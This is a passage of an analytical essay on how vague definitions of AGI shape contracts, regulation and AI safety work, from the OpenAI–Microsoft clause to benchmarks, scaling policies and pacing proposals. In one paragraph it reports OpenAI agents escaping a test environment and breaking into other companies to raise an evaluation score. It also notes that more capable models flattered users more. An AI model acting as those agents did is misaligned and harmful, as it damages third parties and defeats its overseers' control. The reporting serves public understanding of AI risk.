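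*The New York Times* judged the project by its public promise and by its use to industry. In June 1992 it reported that Japan had spent more than $400 million, had missed many of its goals and was offering the software free to anyone. Japanese computer makers had little use for ICOT's special hardware because ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who ran ICOT, complained that outsiders had exaggerated the aims and then faulted the project for missing them. He was partly right, but the project's own 1981 plans had included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy. That target was also testable, and the project dropped it long before the final evaluation.

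### The AGI clause

Lighthill could give an opinion and leave the decision to the council, but OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract, so their test for reaching it had to settle who owned what. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the clause's public wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

OpenAI published its charter, which defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", in April 2018. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Only OpenAI's board could declare that this had happened, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership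 Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The charter gave Microsoft little basis for disputing such a declaration, since it doesn't specify how to count valuable work or whose performance represents "humans".

A 2023 agreement reportedly added the $100 billion profit test. According to The Information in December 2024, that sum was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, so meeting the test meant being able to pay them in full. This protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI. People could still dispute whether the test had been met, because the ability to generate $100 billion can only be forecast until the money has been earned.

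It is unclear how far the test limited the board. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI could decide alone until October 2025 whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early. People saw OpenAI's power to decide as leverage to change or end Microsoft's rights.

OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, so the company could no longer settle the question alone. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. The companies also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from verification. Microsoft stood to lose, but much less than before, because it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.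 Microsoft could also now pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it would be subject to compute thresholds far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed that a panel would judge whether AGI had been reached, but they did not disclose its members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. The Decoder also noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now preferred to talk about building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant.

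On February 27, 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that they had not changed their contract's definition of AGI or the process for deciding whether it had been reached. Neither company gained new rights. Amazon and other new partners now knew that Microsoft's claims still stood, but the public still had no definition to check.

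Two months later the companies changed the terms. The summary that OpenAI (2026) published on April 27 does not mention AGI.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
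| Sale of OpenAI's models to developers | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |

OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so OpenAI can't end them early by declaring AGI, nor can Microsoft extend them by denying it. Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, supported that reading in September when he said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

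The payments now had an end date that both companies could check. The companies may have had reasons for the change besides the difficulty of defining AGI. OpenAI also became free to sell all its products through other cloud providers, and the companies said they wanted greater predictability.

### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter also commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. This commitment was meant to prevent a late race in which companies skip safety precautions. The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

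This is more specific than most statements about AGI because it gives a probability and a period. But success still means building AGI, and somebody has to judge the probability. For example, Demis Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is compatible with a chance of success within two years that is above or below one half, and it isn't clear whether he meant his own company or the whole industry.

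In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and names no outside judge. OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a competitor met these conditions, and it would lose its independent position if it said yes. A rival has no way to invoke the promise, whereas Microsoft could have gone to court over the profit test in its contract, even though profit was a poor measure of intelligence.

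### Two declarations in September 2026

No payment depended on Brockman's declaration of AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

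Brockman did indicate what had persuaded him. According to Fortune (2026), he thought that an AI able to operate a computer as a person does could mark the start of the AGI era, an idea he had been thinking about since he joined OpenAI in 2015. This standard is more concrete than the charter's, but it is his own. Evidence about economically valuable work would have been more relevant to the charter's definition, but the launch left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of such work, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

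Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition, although he had used at least two before. He and Nvidia had described AGI as a system that passes professional examinations with top scores, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, reported that Huang had already announced in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved. The standard then was whether AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang's September post did not mention this test. Nobody has shown that Astra meets it.

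Huang also had a financial interest in the answer. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and he promised in his post that another 400,000 Nvidia chips would come online next. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center where OpenAI trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) contrasts his certainty with OpenAI's official account, which listed benchmark results at the launch and avoided the term AGI. Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but without a stated test, readers had little besides his credibility to judge it by.

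The critics disagreed about what was wrong with the claim. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought it was probably false. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson thought nobody could judge the claim without a stable definition. Walsh's position is riskier because people could search for such failures and find none, although he set no limit on how long they may keep looking.

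The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus has changed tests too. He helped develop the definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Roytburg describes a ten-point list by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult can do, and mastering a new video game within hours, which many can. A skeptic can raise the standard after each success as freely as a company can lower it before a launch. Marcus at least published his requirements, so others can point out that some are too hard.

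Before the launch, Altman had said that declaring AGI would have no significance and had called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed that it was a marketing term but thought it still mattered to OpenAI, because the company needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Asking the bond market

Investors can judge without agreeing on a definition because they have to set prices, but stock prices are a poor test of AGI. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead, which could happen whether or not Astra was AGI.

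The economist Basil Halperin prefers real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. If people expect to be much richer in the future, they have less reason to save now, and borrowers must offer more to attract their money. A standard formula in economics puts it this way:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Halperin's rule of thumb is that θ is about 1, so each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to the real rate. If investors came to expect growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, real rates should rise by about eight points.

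Real rates have not risen that far. They climbed three to four percentage points after 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to spending on data centers, but Astra added little to the rise. Halperin also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. He thinks this could mean the new models disappointed investors.

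An advantage of this test is that no AI company controls the score. But it measures expected growth, which regulation, a shortage of chips or slow adoption could hold back even if a machine matched people at most cognitive tasks. Investors could also be wrong, or could have priced in a new model before its release. A high rate would be ambiguous too. In a 2023 paper, Halperin and two co-authors argued that fear of human extinction would also raise real rates, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save.

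### Governments

No government certifies AGI. Brockman told reporters that US officials had reviewed Astra before its release and asked for no changes. Constantin notes that the review was voluntary and, under its express terms, did not count as approval. The European Commission can evaluate a model only after it is on the EU market.

The US government has made the term "superintelligence" less informative. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", though the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but the order applies the name to all AI. Under this usage, nobody has to decide whether a company has reached superintelligence, and officials who want to regulate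 only the most powerful systems need another way to identify them.

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

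A developer can estimate the number before training starts. For most language models it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model, called parameters, and D is the number of pieces of text, called tokens, it processes during training. Each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Two engineers with the same records should arrive at about the same figure, whatever they think of intelligence.

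The largest developers now pass both thresholds quickly. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a reasonable guess for recent hardware, 100,000 of them reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ in less than 12 days.

Compute is a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate as methods improve. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 could be matched two years later with about an eighth as many, and the European presumption would not apply to the new model. Training compute also leaves out the extra computing a model can use while it works on a problem. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute thresholds as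 a first filter to find models that deserve closer examination, not as the sole basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take.

The EU's law works somewhat like this. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing one after considering criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. Officials still have to use judgment, but a company knows who made the decision and can ask for a reassessment after six months.

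## What the goal of general intelligence does to safety work

A regulator can count training operations without deciding what AGI is. AI safety researchers have found the question harder to avoid, because many entered the field worried about AGI. They try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through mistakes, misuse or aims the developers never intended.

Some commentators credit the goal of AGI with bringing money and staff into safety work. Others complain that it lets companies put off their obligations, draws attention away from harms AI already causes, or allows ordinary gains in ability to pass as safety progress. The evidence for some of these claims is much better than for others.

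### Money, staff and papers

According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 did policy, advocacy and similar work. The count includes organizations that focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it, though one reader objected that dozens were missing. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year, while another reader guessed that the workforce making AI more capable grew by 30% to 40% a year. Over five years, those rates would multiply technical safety staff by 2.6 and capabilities staff by 3.7 to 5.4, so safety researchers would become a smaller share of a much larger field.

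Nobody publishes a reliable total for AI safety funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists funders individually. Longview, which directs money for donors, reported more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The running total on its website then rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, but the bulletin could count only the AI grants that Coefficient had made public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in 2025, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

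The best figures on research papers come from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to classify 9,439 generative AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Five companies and six American universities published these papers between January 2020 and March 2025.

| Figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2025 | About 1,100 | Full-time equivalents at organizations that work on AGI safety or related policy |
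| Longview, 2026 | About $350 million | The increase in the first half of the year, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures, 2026 | $100 million | Planned donations |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | About $29 million | The AI share of its grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $20 million to $40 million | Planned grants |
| Company papers, 2020 to early 2025 | 16% | Papers on safety or reliability, including bias, privacy and ordinary errors |
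| University papers, same period | 12% | The same |

These amounts can't be added up to get a total for the field, because the same dollars can appear in several places. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of one safety research group. Still, the 2026 figures for the three funders in the table come to less than $500 million, about 0.1% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest that year. The figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

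Much more money may be coming to AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) starts from another writer's estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets and models how much would reach AI safety once donors have turned their holdings into cash, decided how fast to give and chosen among causes. Its results are scenarios, so they should be counted separately from grants already paid.

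Without the idea of AGI, probably few of the 1,100 would be working on safety, since the count is of people at organizations concerned with AGI. The work behind the 16% and 12% depends less on that idea, because companies have to reduce errors and protect privacy in any product. The idea also attracted people both to building AI and to studying its risks. Dario Amodei joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up medical research, and he was studying its risks by 2016, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He later co-founded Anthropic, the frontier AI company he now runs. A full account of how AGI affected safety work would have to include the labs founded by people who were worried about the risks.

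### The 20% pledge

Critics argue that a duty tied to an undefined moment never has to be met. OpenAI's charter contains such a duty, a promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI. A better-documented case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI warned of "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems and pledged it, over that period, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

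The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got the promised resources, citing people familiar with its work. Quartz reported that managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. A New Yorker investigation, summarized by Tech Brew in April 2026, put the team's share of computing power at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. A former researcher said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

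This history only partly fits the critics' argument. The pledge had a percentage and an end date, and neither depended on anyone declaring AGI. But it had no schedule and no outside judge. OpenAI could have supplied 1% for three years and still maintained that the rest would come in the fourth, and nobody outside the company could inspect the accounts.

But such a distant goal probably hurt the team in daily negotiations. Suppose a product team and a safety team both want the same thousand chips this month. The product team has a launch date, and the safety team has a problem that may become urgent in several years. A manager can defend choosing the product every time, and after a year the safety team has received no chips. Leike wrote when he left that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Any safety team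 would have had to compete with paying customers for chips, but one that had to demonstrate a particular method before the next model's release could have cited its own deadline.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

People who study discrimination, misinformation or job losses often complain that talk of extinction takes attention away from them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present problems or about AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement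 that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones.

The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in taking this as proof that the complaint is false. The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading some headlines, and people can worry more about one thing without worrying less about another. But a foundation with $30 million to give away has less for one problem if it gives more to another, and a senator with one hearing to schedule faces the same tradeoff.

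There is some evidence that the extinction message is less effective. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for groups that campaign or advise on communication, so they have a practical interest in the answer but no obvious reason to prefer one result.

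Most AI safety research is ordinary engineering, judging by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, followed the citations of eleven influential papers, and sorted the resulting 383 papers on AI safety into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system misclassify its input. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

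The review's method favors that conclusion, though. One of the search terms was "robust", a word engineers use constantly and philosophers of superintelligence rarely use. The review also left out most unpublished papers and the online forums where much of the debate about AGI takes place, and it ended in November 2023. It shows that a large practical literature exists under the name of safety, but not what the frontier labs chose to work on.

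Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of generative AI papers from AI companies and universities for words connected with eight areas where deployed AI can do harm, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers touched any of these areas, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its co-authors' institutions, which gave the companies 9 papers on medical uses and the universities 53. The companies had 6 on behavioral problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of those dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, although lawsuits over such harms had already begun.

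Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk, which locates the danger in the model itself and so encourages tests before release. Their data can't separate the two. Whatever a company believes about AGI, it has good reason not to publish evidence that its product harms people, because that evidence could be used against it in court. Companies also hold the records of how people use their systems and rarely share them. Universities have fewer products to protect, but they did only slightly better. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, so all the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

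The complaint is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion. It is better supported as a claim about corporate research, where there is a real gap, but profit and secrecy could explain that gap without the goal of AGI playing any part.

### When greater ability counts as safety

If safety means that an AI does what people want, then almost any improvement makes it safer, because people want competent assistants. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, worried that developers could use this ambiguity to present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that takes the risks of advanced AI seriously. They devised a test to find out which safety benchmarks mainly measure ability:

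1. Give a group of models a set of ordinary ability benchmarks, and put all the results on a common scale.
2. Find the weighted combination of those benchmarks on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. Each model's value on it is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by a safety benchmark, and measure how well the two rankings agree.

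The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings.

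Ren and colleagues used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks. A single component accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores among the models. In the results below, a higher score on a safety benchmark always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
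| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, sex and race | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

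Ability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three rows behave like three more ability benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with ability. In the last two rows the correlation is negative, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more about dangerous biology.

The choice of formula alone can turn a measure of safety into a measure of ability. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and it matters because people rely on systems that sound confident. If one model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes a term for uncertainty, which here is p(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. The first model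 scores 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and the second scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The second score is about five times worse only because that model is less accurate. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 on a test of general knowledge, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general ability. A model that believes fewer medical myths is safer to ask about medicine. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems will shrink anyway as models improve, so money meant for safety should go to the problems that won't. That inference is less secure than the correlations. The companies with the most computing power also tend to do the most safety training, so some of the apparent effect of ability may come from that training. The sample is also small. Two unrelated rankings of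 26 independent models would still show a correlation beyond ±0.4 about one time in twenty by chance, so the true correlation for Discrim-Eval could easily be zero.

Later studies confirm the problem and show that the remedy is more complicated. Meera Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior often correlated more strongly, positively or negatively, with ability benchmarks than with benchmarks for the same safety quality. One question in a popular bias test says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may answer "John" out of prejudice or carelessness, so better reasoning raises the score even if the prejudice remains. This is often the only bias test companies report when they release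 a model.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four safety tests for AI agents. In one, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure, ahead of five of the 21 models tested. Another test lowers an agent's safety score for each part of a harmful task it completes and gives no separate credit for refusing, so an agent that lacks the skill to do the task can score as well as one that refuses. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked safest of 18 on this test but was the worst at recognizing harmless records in the record-labeling test.

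Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared when they included 18. Applying Ren and colleagues' method to a new benchmark therefore requires more than seven models. The weaknesses may be general. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommended borrowing from older fields of risk management, including measures that express probability.

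Of the four claims about AGI's influence, this one is supported by the best measurements. But the problem comes from the vagueness of the word "safety", since a developer with no interest in AGI could report the same flattering scores. Ren and colleagues found that researchers also have a motive to report such scores when they apply for grants.

### Naming the danger

Frontier labs have tried to avoid both ambiguities with capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and applies stated safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. This approach is close to Helen Toner's advice to name the particular change you have in mind, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI.

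Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for help with weapons. These are the versions in force in mid-2025.

| | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Named ability | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats |
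| Compared with | What such people could do without the model | The tools available in 2021 |
| Safeguard | Stronger protection against theft of the model, and filters that block dangerous requests | Protections against misuse and theft that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
| When it applies | Before release, and for security once the model exists | Before release, and in part during development |
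| Who decides | The chief executive and a designated safety officer | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group |

Both are far better specified than AGI, and an outside expert could at least design a test for either. Neither is a full milestone, because "significantly" and "meaningful" are used instead of numbers and each company judges itself. OpenAI's baseline is firmer because the tools of 2021 don't change. If the comparison were with whatever is on the market, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last one.

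One advantage of the policies over promises about AGI is that doubt can trigger them, whereas with AGI uncertainty has mostly been a reason to wait. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it never announced that the model definitely had. In one of its trials, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Two months later OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer.

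### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

The companies rewrote the policies as their models approached the thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracked and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September. Anthropic added more thresholds in March 2025, but days before it released Opus 4 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer covered theft of the model by certain employees.

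Testing became harder too. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had reached the top of most automated tests for this ability. Anthropic relied largely on a survey of 16 of its own staff, none of whom thought the model could replace such a researcher. They knew the work better than outsiders would, but they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

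Later that month Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version, which dropped the commitment to stop training a more powerful model if adequate safeguards weren't ready. The company instead promised regular public reports on risk and a published plan of safety goals, which it did not treat as binding in the same way. Anthropic argued that the tests often gave ambiguous results, that no single company could put some of the strongest protections in place, and that stopping alone would only let less careful developers take the lead.

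Some revision is reasonable, because the first versions were guesses about systems that didn't exist. Adding a threshold for manipulation demands little of a company while no model is near it, but removing a duty to stop, just as tests stop ruling out the danger, changes what the company has to do. A more exact threshold would have made the change easier to criticize but would not have prevented it, because the company bound by the rule could also rewrite it. Anthropic's argument about competitors also implies that the rule has to come from outside the company, since a rule that one developer can't keep alone requires an agreement or a government.

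### Proposals with dates

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies were asking for such an agreement. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

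A week later, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison found 1,324 by August 2. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then had his own company. The letter asks the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions that companies and countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers wanted the option of slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The newsletter writer thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and also stressed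 that it was only for the option.

The letter describes a prisoner's dilemma. A lab loses ground if it slows down alone and gains ground if it carries on while the others slow down, so all of them may carry on even if they would all prefer to slow down together. Tools for checking what rivals are doing could change that. But the letter specifies no ability that should trigger a slowdown, no pace and no date, which helps explain how so many employees of competing companies could sign it. In early September, the legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework at once, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026).

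Amodei called for a slowdown that month, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. In November he set out what a law might contain, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would require a lab to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

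The waiting period is unusually concrete, because anyone with access to the lab's records could count the days. Most of the difficulty is in defining "much stronger". If a law left the term undefined, a lab could avoid the wait by releasing a series of modest improvements. Lawmakers could set a capability threshold as the trigger, but they would then need tests that still work on the newest models, and Anthropic's experience in February suggests that it is hard to keep producing such tests.

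The plan's critics object mostly to its author. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competitors. The charge has some merit, since a company that is ahead when everyone has to wait will still be ahead afterwards, and large firms can afford evaluators more easily than small ones. But the plan applies to frontier labs, so Anthropic would have to wait too. The accusation also doesn't address whether the rules would reduce the danger.

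The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the accord, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Anyone will be able to check on January 1 whether each company has an auditor, but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which will establish what the auditors should look for, are not due until January 31, 2027.

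## How programs with specified milestones work

In a program with specified milestones, people are supposed to write the test before anyone starts the work. Under the White House accord, by contrast, companies have to hire auditors before the standards are due.

A program with specified milestones usually has four parts. Experts first write down the result they want, how to measure it and when it is due. The funder then pays several teams, which either compete on the same task or divide a large one between them. Before the work is finished, everyone agrees on a test, including the materials, the scoring rule and who does the scoring. The funder uses the results to decide which teams, if any, get more money.

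George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, turned much of this into a list of questions for anyone proposing research. One is what the midterm and final exams will be. According to the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, applicants to DARPA and to ARPA-E, its younger counterpart for energy research, still more or less have to answer his questions.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971 to 1976

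In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted a computer that could understand any English speaker using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee led by John Pierce, the Bell Labs critic of speech recognition, advised against the project. Roberts's own advisers, including the AI pioneer Allen Newell, supported an easier target, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, a quiet room and a restricted subject. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to continue the project for five more.

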